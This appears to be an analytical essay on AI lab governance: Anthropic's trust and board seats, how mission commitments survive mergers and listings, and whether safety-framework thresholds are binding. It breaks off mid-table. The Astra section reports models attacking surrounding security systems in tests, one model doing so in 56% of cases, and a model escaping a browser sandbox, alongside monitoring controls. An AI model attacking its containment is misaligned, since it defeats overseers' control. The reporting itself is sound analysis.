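Most of the people a mission commitment protects cannot sue to enforce it, and *Musk v. Altman* showed that a donor who can sue may do so too late. Anthropic instead gave a trust the power to elect directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right to elect one director, then two, then a majority of the board, as the company reached a series of dates and fundraising totals. The company reached the last milestone in November 2024, but in October 2026 one of the board seats the trust fills was vacant, so the directors it had chosen were only half of those in office.

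### A stockholder without a financial stake

The idea dates from 2021, when Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the trust into the documents for its first major investment round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that even in a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic expected AI to bring large costs and benefits to people who never deal with the company, so it wanted some of its directors to answer to a stockholder who would take those people into account.

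The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which have almost no financial value but let it elect and remove some of the directors. They work like the OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock, except that the Foundation appoints every director. The trust cannot give directors orders, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. It would have to choose directors willing to do so.

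Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which pursues a goal and has no beneficiaries, so its founding agreement has to name someone else to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the company's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Both are more likely to complain that the trustees are too strict than too lenient.

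Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures. Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company.

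Matheny left the trust in December 2023, and Christiano, the trustee with the most technical knowledge of AI safety, left in April 2024. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Later appointments to the trust include Richard Fontaine, whom Anthropic describes as a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, and it matters because the trustees have to recognise directors who can judge technical risks.

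### How the board changed

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by the blogger ailabwatch, describes the certificate, which the blogger obtained from the state of Delaware in June 2024. The certificate entitled the trust to elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from that November. According to a passage quoted in a comment on the post, the trust would gain its third seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Since the third seat was due in November 2024, the board must have made that determination around March 2024, when Amazon invested another $2.75 billion.

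The table shows how these steps would affect a board vote if Anthropic's management wanted to release a model, every director elected by the trust voted against the release, and every other director voted for it. All the seats are filled except in the October 2026 row.

| Stage | Seats the trust can fill | Vote on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first milestone | 0 of 5 | Passes 5–0 |
| First milestone, expected in September 2023 | 1 of 5 | Passes 4–1 |
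| Second milestone, July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Passes 3–2 |
| Final milestone, November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Fails 2–3 |
| October 2026, with one of the trust's seats vacant | 4 of 7 | Ties 3–3 and passes on the chief executive's extra vote |
| Larger board with every seat filled | 4 of 7 | Fails 3–4 |

The trust fell behind its schedule. Anthropic announced the trust's first director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, in May 2024, about eight months late. Kreps resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong that October, counted three other directors elected by the trust: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but only the trust had a seat left to fill. The remaining directors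 were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

Under the certificate, the chief executive casts an extra vote if the board is tied, unless he has a conflict of interest. The trust's failure to replace Kreps therefore gave the casting vote to the executive whom the trust is supposed to help oversee. The trustees could have ended this at any time by electing a fourth director.

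Another weakness in earlier versions of the certificate was that certain decisions, listed in a private agreement with investors, needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. The trust's full set of three directors would have made up only 60% of the five-member board, so they could not have approved these decisions on their own. The clause was gone by October 2026, according to loops.

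The trust's seats gave it some protection for its rights before they gave it a majority of the board. In 2024, Anthropic needed the votes of at least 75% of the board, or four of its five directors, to change the trust's rights in the certificate. Two directors elected by the trust could block such a change, so the trust had this protection from the second milestone.

### Why the milestones are dates and money

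Nobody can seriously dispute whether 24 May 2027 has arrived. The amount a company has raised is a little less certain, because people could argue over whether to count an instalment that an investor has promised but not yet paid, but accountants can settle that kind of question from bank records and contracts. The dispute over the Syntimmune milestone took a full trial to settle, and a test for AGI would be far harder to apply.

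The two kinds of milestone also support each other. Anthropic's own board decided when the company had raised $6 billion, so directors who wanted to keep the trust from gaining a majority could have delayed that finding. But the delay would have worked only until May 2027, when the trust would have gained its majority anyway. Anthropic also could not easily avoid the fundraising milestone by raising less, since it needed the money to compete.

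Anthropic linked the trust's power to the company's growth, arguing that young companies often work best with simple governance, while a mature company affects more people and needs more checks. Phasing in that power also allowed Anthropic to correct mistakes in an untested design.

However, money raised is only a rough guide to how dangerous a company's models are. More money usually allows a developer to train larger models, but Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, more than 23 times the final milestone of $6 billion, and still held about $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments. Revenue does not count as money raised, either. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was almost three times the final milestone, so a developer that funded itself from sales could build very powerful models without coming near a fundraising milestone.

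For Anthropic the mismatch was on the cautious side, because the trust gained its majority two and a half years before the deadline. At a company that raised money more slowly but made a technical breakthrough, the trust would have had to wait for the deadline while the models were already dangerous.

The schedule also ended in 2024, so the trust will gain no new power if a future Anthropic model is far more dangerous than today's. One provision does depend on capability. Anthropic must notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. The trust can't veto the transfer, but the notice gives it time to act through its directors. The certificate also required notice before a transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes, and in 2024 the notice period was only five calendar days. The OpenAI Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. Anthropic also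 consults the trustees about changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework.

### Who can change or abolish the trust

The company's lawyers describe three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders can agree to a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can act without the trustees' consent. In 2024 ailabwatch interpreted the certificate's voting thresholds as the details of this third method. Stockholders could meet the thresholds group by group or all together.

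| Whose votes | Needed until November 2025 | Needed since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group by group: founders' voting shares | A majority | 75% |
| Group by group: Series A preferred stock, held by the earliest large investors | A majority | 50% |
| Group by group: other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75% |
| All together: every voting share except the trust's | 75% | 85% |

On these terms the founders had a veto over the group-by-group method, and they could also block the other method if they held more than 15% of the votes. Google and Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars, held no voting shares. An outside investor therefore could not have abolished the trust against the founders' wishes, but the founders could have abolished it with enough support from investors.

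ailabwatch had made the main case against the trust earlier, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The trust exists to resist people with enormous financial incentives, yet those people can apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The post also pointed to OpenAI, where the nonprofit's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 but could not make the decision last.

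Anthropic responds that the trust is an experiment, that people rarely get something like this right on the first try, and that a permanent structure with a serious flaw could have damaged both the company and its mission. The thresholds rise, it says, because the need for changes should fall as the company gains experience, while the stakes increase. Morley and colleagues describe the override more plainly, as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. ailabwatch later tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". It was also reassured that stockholders' right to enforce the trust is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules.

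This is a good reason to have had an override in 2023, but it does not explain why Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. Investors can price a risk disclosed to them in confidence, but the public cannot check how strong the trust is. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had also not published a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party. loops suggested that this agreement might limit the trust's choice of directors.

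It is also unclear whether the thresholds allow an override at all. loops read the certificate as amended in September 2026 and found no provision that let other stockholders overrule the trust. They could convert its Class T stock into ordinary shares only with a supermajority and the trust's consent. ailabwatch noticed similar wording in 2024 and thought it too strange to be right.

Delaware law makes the reading more plausible. Under § 242 the trust, as the only holder of Class T stock, would normally have its own vote on any change to the certificate that harmed it. Changing the trust itself, for instance by replacing its trustees or their instructions, would be a simple way to avoid that vote. The override that Anthropic and its lawyers describe is therefore probably in the unpublished trust agreement.

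### The trust after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust now holds one Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the trust's voting rights do not depend on its financial stake and that Anthropic cannot dilute them by issuing more shares. Public investors bought Class A shares, which have one vote each but no vote on the trust's four seats.

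The other large change was a single new Class F share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of them can decide. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings for the founders that add up to about 1.7 billion shares, roughly 13% of the total at the time of the listing.

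The nearest precedent is probably the New York Times Company, where a family trust controls the class of shares that elects most of the directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the Times as one of the models for Anthropic's structure. Unlike the family, Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake to protect.

Anthropic's listing protected the trust from new investors but gave more power to the people the trust is supposed to check. Anthropic needed a new formula for overriding the trust because the old one counted votes by class of preferred stock, which investors normally convert into ordinary shares when a company lists. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can now overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees vote through Class E shares, and the number of these shares depends almost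 entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity.

If thezvi is right, investors who care only about returns cannot remove the trust on their own, as its designers intended. But Anthropic's leaders and staff could, and they are the people most likely to disagree with the trust about a model they have built and want to release. Employees who have given away much of their stock may be less tempted by money than ordinary investors, but they could still sincerely believe the trustees are wrong, and a safeguard has to work in that case too.

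Because the trust elects a majority of the directors, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust still chooses its own four directors. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both apparently elected by the trust.

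Control will shift again when most of the co-founders have left and the Class F share ends. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. The trust will still elect the majority, but without a bloc of founders on the board. Outsiders can observe a founder's departure almost as easily as a date. But thezvi expects the shift to come well after the date Anthropic itself anticipates for the "singularity", a point at which AI progress accelerates beyond human control or prediction. If so, Anthropic would make its most dangerous decisions while the founders still held half the votes.

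## Do mission commitments survive a sale, a merger or a stock-market listing?

Anthropic's trust kept its board seats when the company listed its shares in November 2026, but mission commitments do not always survive a deal of that size. Whether they do depends mainly on which document contains them and who must consent to a change.

### What carries over in each kind of deal

The table gives the default rules for a Delaware corporation.

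| Transaction | What carries over | Whose consent the law requires | What the new majority can rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sale | Everything, except contracts that let a partner leave when control changes | The holders who sell | The certificate and bylaws, once it controls the board |
| Merger | Contracts and debts | The board and a majority of the outstanding voting shares | The certificate, which the merger agreement itself can replace |
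| Asset sale | Only the contracts and debts that the buyer takes on | The board and the same majority, if the company sells substantially all its assets | The buyer starts with its own documents |
| Conversion to another legal form or state | Contracts and debts, because the company remains the same | The board and the same majority | A new governing document replaces the certificate |
| Stock-market listing | Contracts, apart from any that end at a listing | Nobody's for the listing itself, but the usual votes for a new certificate | Whatever the certificate lets ordinary stockholders change |

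A published policy such as the OpenAI Charter has no protection in any of these deals, because management can withdraw it before or afterwards.

A company's contracts are more likely to survive a merger intact than its certificate of incorporation. Buyers often use a reverse triangular merger, in which a new subsidiary of the buyer merges into the target, which survives under the buyer's ownership. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that such a merger does not assign the target's contracts, so a ban on assignment did not apply. A promise to a business partner would therefore normally remain in force, but a promise in the target's certificate could disappear on the day of the merger.

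A special class of shares can disappear in the same way. A class normally votes separately on a certificate amendment that harms it, but Delaware courts do not automatically extend that right to a merger with the same effect. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred stockholders a vote on such a merger because their certificate covered changes made "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A mission lock that relies on a class of shares needs similar wording to secure that vote. The OpenAI Foundation's approval rights cover a sale of the company, so this gap should not affect them.

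In an asset sale, the buyer gets the technology but does not take on the seller's mission unless it agrees to. If OpenAI had accepted the $97.4 billion that Musk's group offered for its assets in 2025, the nonprofit would have kept its charitable purpose and the money, but without such an agreement the group would have owed nothing to the mission. An attorney general could have asked a court to stop the sale, but an ordinary company's mission does not have that protection.

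Until 2022, a Delaware corporation needed the consent of every stockholder to convert into another kind of entity or to move to another state by conversion. It now needs only a majority of the voting shares.

Directors can also influence whether a mission survives a sale through their choice of buyer. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who sell control for cash must seek the best price reasonably available. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can also weigh its stated public benefit, so they could probably accept a lower bid from a buyer who promised to preserve the mission. Courts have not settled how much lower that bid could be.

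### The vote to drop public benefit status

Under Delaware's old § 363, reproduced in Justia's *2019 Delaware Code* (2019), an ordinary corporation needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to become a PBC, whether by amending its certificate or by merging. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, a PBC needed the same two-thirds vote to become an ordinary corporation.

The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341*, which the governor signed on 16 July 2020, removed both requirements. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes the change as a reduction to a simple majority, meant to make it easier to become a PBC. Making it easier to give up PBC status as well has some logic, since investors may accept the status more readily if they know they can reverse it, but the legislature could have eased only the conversion to a PBC.

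The change matters most at listed companies, where many shareholders never vote. Both thresholds count all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. If holders of 75% of the shares vote, dropping the status takes about 67% of the votes cast, compared with about 89% under the old rule.

The present rule also makes it harder for a single large holder to protect the mission. With its 26% stake at the October 2025 closing, the OpenAI Foundation would have needed the support of another 7% to 8% to block a vote under the old rule, and would need another 24% under the present one. The Foundation does not depend on this vote, because OpenAI Group cannot change its mission without the Foundation's written approval, but most PBCs have no stockholder with that power.

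The old rule covered only mergers in which stockholders would receive shares in a company without public benefit status, so by its wording a cash merger needed just an ordinary majority vote. A company that wants more protection can write a two-thirds requirement for every kind of merger into its certificate.

### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010 to build AGI, negotiated protection for its mission before Google bought it in January 2014. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported at the time that the deal included an AI ethics board. The companies did not announce who would sit on the board or what it could do.

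The first detailed account came five years later in Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, an article for The Economist's magazine 1843. It reported that the two companies had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the sale. According to a person familiar with the deal, the agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. Another source said all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

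This was a capability trigger, and it predated OpenAI's. It was also more ambitious than the Microsoft clause, because it concerned control of AGI inside the company that owned the laboratory. Hodson's source believed it gave DeepMind "solid legal backing". However, the reported parties were DeepMind and Google, which owned all of DeepMind's shares. A sole shareholder can ordinarily replace a company's directors, so anyone at DeepMind who tried to sue Google could have lost the authority to do so.

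The founders' bargaining power therefore came mostly from outside the contract. Hodson describes the staff's loyalty to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Google's fear of losing them to competitors. But DeepMind relied on Google for money. It lost £282 million in 2017, and most of the work it billed for that year was for other companies in Google's group.

DeepMind's health division, which handled sensitive patient data, gave an early sign of how the company's safeguards might fare. DeepMind had created an independent panel to review the division. In November 2018 it announced that the team behind its main health product would join Google, and the panel came to an end. The panel depended on DeepMind's organisational structure, which Google could change.

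DeepMind's founders also wanted a more independent corporate structure. *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (Slashdot, 2021) quotes a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report that they had considered a legal form used by nonprofit groups because they did not think a single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations with Google were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

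The Verge identified this body as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council and noted that the Journal had not mentioned what happened to the 2014 board. Neither company has announced that the Review Agreement ended, so the agreement may still exist. It would now be difficult to apply, because Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023 (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). If the combined laboratory built AGI, the parties would first have to decide how much of it was DeepMind's technology.

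Only DeepMind, and perhaps its founders, could have objected to any of this. DeepMind's staff learned in April 2021 that the bid for independence had failed, and the public learned a month later from a newspaper report that cited anonymous sources.

### xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk founded his AI company, xAI, in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. Its publicly registered purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its performance against this purpose each year and to publish a report.

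In 2024 xAI dropped its benefit corporation status without announcing it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a watchdog group whose staff also helped write Not for Private Gain's reports on OpenAI, found the change in xAI's corporate filings. According to a summary on Dailymotion, CNBC then reported the change, and xAI never published the impact reports expected of a benefit corporation.

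Hardly anyone seems to have noticed at the time. In May 2025 Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, still described xAI as "a public benefit corporation" in a court filing against OpenAI, as an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC points out. Fortune (2025) made the same mistake that month when comparing OpenAI's plans with other AI companies' structures.

The watchdog accused xAI of using the status for publicity. The missing reports are consistent with that, but they do not prove why xAI adopted the status or dropped it. Dropping it was an ordinary corporate decision, and xAI's directors and stockholders were best placed to oppose it. But they had invested in a private company that Musk ran, so they had little reason to fight him over a purpose that might reduce their returns. No attorney general had to review the change, because xAI had never been a charity.

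xAI had dropped its mission commitment before its mergers. The company combined with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. SpaceX listed its own shares that June at a value of around $1.8 trillion, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, its directors would at least have had to consider its public benefit purpose when they agreed to each merger. Owners who expect to sell can avoid this duty by removing a mission commitment early, when few people are watching.

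### OpenAI's planned listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. It had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*) and thought some strategic moves might be easier while it was private (SmartAsset, *OpenAI IPO Date*). Sam Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" while concerns about AI safety are so prominent, according to NPR.

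A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's Class N stock, but the new certificate of incorporation that companies usually adopt when they list could weaken it. Investors' preferred shares typically convert into ordinary shares at that point, and the company rewrites the terms of its other classes. OpenAI could leave Class N unchanged or ask the Foundation to accept weaker rights, such as appointing only a majority of the directors.

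The second option would need the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to California. Most of the Foundation's directors would be on both sides of the negotiation. As of September 2026, Not for Private Gain had found no amendments to the certificate since the restructuring. It asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a listing, and to publish the Foundation's approval of any change that needed it.

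The unpublished contract behind the Safety and Security Committee's approval right is more worrying. Listing does not normally end a contract, but many agreements between private companies and their investors expire when the company goes public. If this contract has such a clause, it could lapse without anyone amending it. OpenAI would then struggle to show that it was keeping its agreements with the attorneys general, which provide for the approval right. Not for Private Gain notes that the company has not confirmed that the right remains in place.

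A stock-market listing might help outsiders. OpenAI would probably have to file the contract with its registration statement, because the Foundation is its controlling stockholder. The public might then learn what counts as a safety issue, unless OpenAI redacted that part. Investors could also sue if the company misled them about the committee's powers.

They would not have long to read it, because a company that files confidentially need not publish its registration statement until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Anthropic published its statement on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading 24 days later.

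The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews whether a company's disclosures are adequate, but it cannot require that the nonprofit keep control. Ten state attorneys general have written to it about OpenAI's listing, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, but they asked it to examine the business dealings of Altman, whose personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. That leaves California and Delaware as the outside authorities with an agreed role in protecting the mission.

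California's role depends on what OpenAI tells it. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its November lawsuit that OpenAI answered subpoenas about security incidents with little more than "publicly available information" and redacted messages. If that is true, the state might also have trouble getting a full account of a complicated new certificate in 21 days.

### Does an outside approver make the difference?

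One could conclude from these cases that commitments known only to the parties end without public notice, while changes to commitments that need outside approval are public and require concessions.

| Commitment | Who could have objected | Who was told, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Ethics Board, 2014 | DeepMind and perhaps its founders | The press revealed the board's reported powers in 2019; staff heard in 2021 that the bid for independence had failed | Unknown; Google's executives now review the work |
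| xAI's benefit status, 2023 | xAI's directors and stockholders | Nevada received a filing in 2024; the press reported it in 2025 | xAI dropped it at no visible cost |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control, 2019 | The nonprofit's directors and two attorneys general | OpenAI published its plan in December 2024, ten months before the closing | OpenAI kept the control in a weaker form and made 20 concessions |
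| OpenAI's Class N stock, if OpenAI lists | The Foundation, with a chance for California to go to court | California must have 21 days' notice of a material reduction | Not yet known |

The second and third rows differ sharply. Musk's company gave up its public purpose with a state filing, whereas OpenAI went through what the California Attorney General's Office describes as a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, and had to promise, among other things, to stay in California.

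But xAI does not fit the first half of the claim. Its commitment was public from the start, as was the filing that ended it, yet the commitment ended quietly because nobody outside the company had to agree. Secrecy made things easier for Google and DeepMind, but the lack of an outside approver seems to have mattered more. DeepMind is also weak evidence of a quiet ending, since nobody has established that its agreement ended.

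OpenAI differed from the other two companies in more ways than needing approval from the attorneys general. It was much better known in 2025 than DeepMind was in 2014, a wealthy co-founder was suing it, and former employees were campaigning against its plans. Those pressures might have won some concessions even without the attorneys general. The attorneys general's power depended on OpenAI having started as a charity, so another company could not gain the same protection just by inviting a regulator to its board meetings.

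Private contracts can be hard to change too. OpenAI and Microsoft ended the AGI clause without an outside approver, but each could refuse, so each had to give the other something in return. An outside approver is useful because it can refuse even when both parties want to drop a commitment, as OpenAI and Microsoft may have by April 2026.

An approver also does not see everything. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of having "quietly dropped" references to safety from the nonprofit's mission statement as part of the restructuring, while the attorneys general were negotiating over safety. The change appears to have been in the nonprofit's tax filings, not its certificate, so it probably had little legal effect, but most people learned of it only from later press coverage.

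Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they are not a fair sample. Secret commitments usually become known through leaks, which are more likely when the parties fall out, so some commitments may have survived without outsiders learning of them. The narrower claim that a person with the power to refuse can demand something in return needs less evidence, because it follows from how consent works.

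OpenAI's listing would test that claim better than its restructuring did, because the attorneys general no longer have a pending conversion they can delay. If the Foundation agreed to weaken Class N and California did not go to court within the 21 days, OpenAI could reduce the nonprofit's control without giving up much, even with an outside authority watching.

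## Are the capability thresholds in safety frameworks legally binding?

A safety framework is not binding by itself, because it is a policy that the developer can rewrite. Since January 2026, however, California has been able to fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. Developers have reached some of the thresholds in their frameworks. OpenAI never declared AGI under its contract with Microsoft, but in September 2026 it found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity threshold in its framework.

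### How an if-then commitment works

A safety framework is a set of if-then commitments. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer will put specified safeguards in place before going further. Each commitment needs a definition of the capability, a test for it, a list of safeguards and someone to decide whether the model has passed the test.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity, called High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Until OpenAI has specified the safeguards for Critical models, the framework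 instructs it to "halt further development".

OpenAI starts with automated evaluations and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for more research, including tests by human experts. The group judges all the evidence together, so a score alone does not determine whether the model has reached the threshold. It then makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can halt a release.

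Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. One of the policy's thresholds, which is very similar to OpenAI's High threshold for biology, is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger security and filters against weapons-related requests for Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. Under the policy at the time, Anthropic's chief executive and another employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision.

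OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Both companies could therefore act without settling a question as hard as whether a system is AGI. It helped that no counterparty was involved. A false alarm cost the developer some money and caused some delay, but it did not take a licence away from a business partner.

The lack of another party is also the main weakness, since the company writes the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it and can change it afterwards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, but objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm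 that this has happened, announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

The people who do the testing also matter. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

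### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy went further than OpenAI's, because the company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now instead publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

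Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would not make the world safer. If one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this argument to Time magazine. The company also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that governments had been slow to regulate.

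Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time that he understood the decision but considered it a bad sign. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. The newsletter Transformer described the new policy in a headline as the end of voluntary pauses.

The new condition removes the pledge in a close race, which is when a developer has the strongest reason to cut corners, though Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would achieve little then. The condition is also hard for outsiders to check, more so than whether a model has adequate safeguards, because the size of Anthropic's lead depends on what its competitors have not yet released.

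Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to the change. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot veto an amendment, and the old pledge gave customers and investors no rights.

A developer can still pause without having pledged to. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, Anthropic decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

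### What OpenAI did when Astra reached the Critical threshold

In 2025, OpenAI wrote in its own safety framework that it would halt development of any model at the Critical capability level until it had specified safeguards for that level. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a partial pause. The company stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

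OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. By then, the company had paused reinforcement learning (a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued because it met the new requirements. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

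OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and announced its finding four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the material in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert assessment, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

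In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran all these tests itself and published the results when it was about to start selling Astra.

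OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, but it can argue that it followed the framework, which called for a halt only until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI described such safeguards in August, before it made the formal finding, and it paused the work that did not meet them. The pauses were expensive, and no contract or regulator appears to have required them.

The argument is weaker on timing. OpenAI drew up the safeguards after it already had a model that might need them, so the people deciding what would be adequate also knew what the company would give up to meet each requirement. Not For Private Gain described the measures as "improvised at the moment of need". A threshold is most useful if the developer decides what crossing it will require before anyone is waiting to release a product.

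OpenAI had not updated the framework when it announced the finding on 1 September, and the current version still dated from April 2025. Two weeks earlier, the company had promised only to "evolve" the framework. In 2025 it had said that it "expected" to make an update, so the lack of one was not quite a broken promise. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The post proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries.

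OpenAI's November description of its new process is also loosely worded. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from training to internal use, and another before release. But OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews a report on every covered model before release.

### What the law adds

A developer that ignores its framework has traditionally risked little more than bad publicity. California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, and to follow it. New York and the European Union have adopted related rules.

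| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
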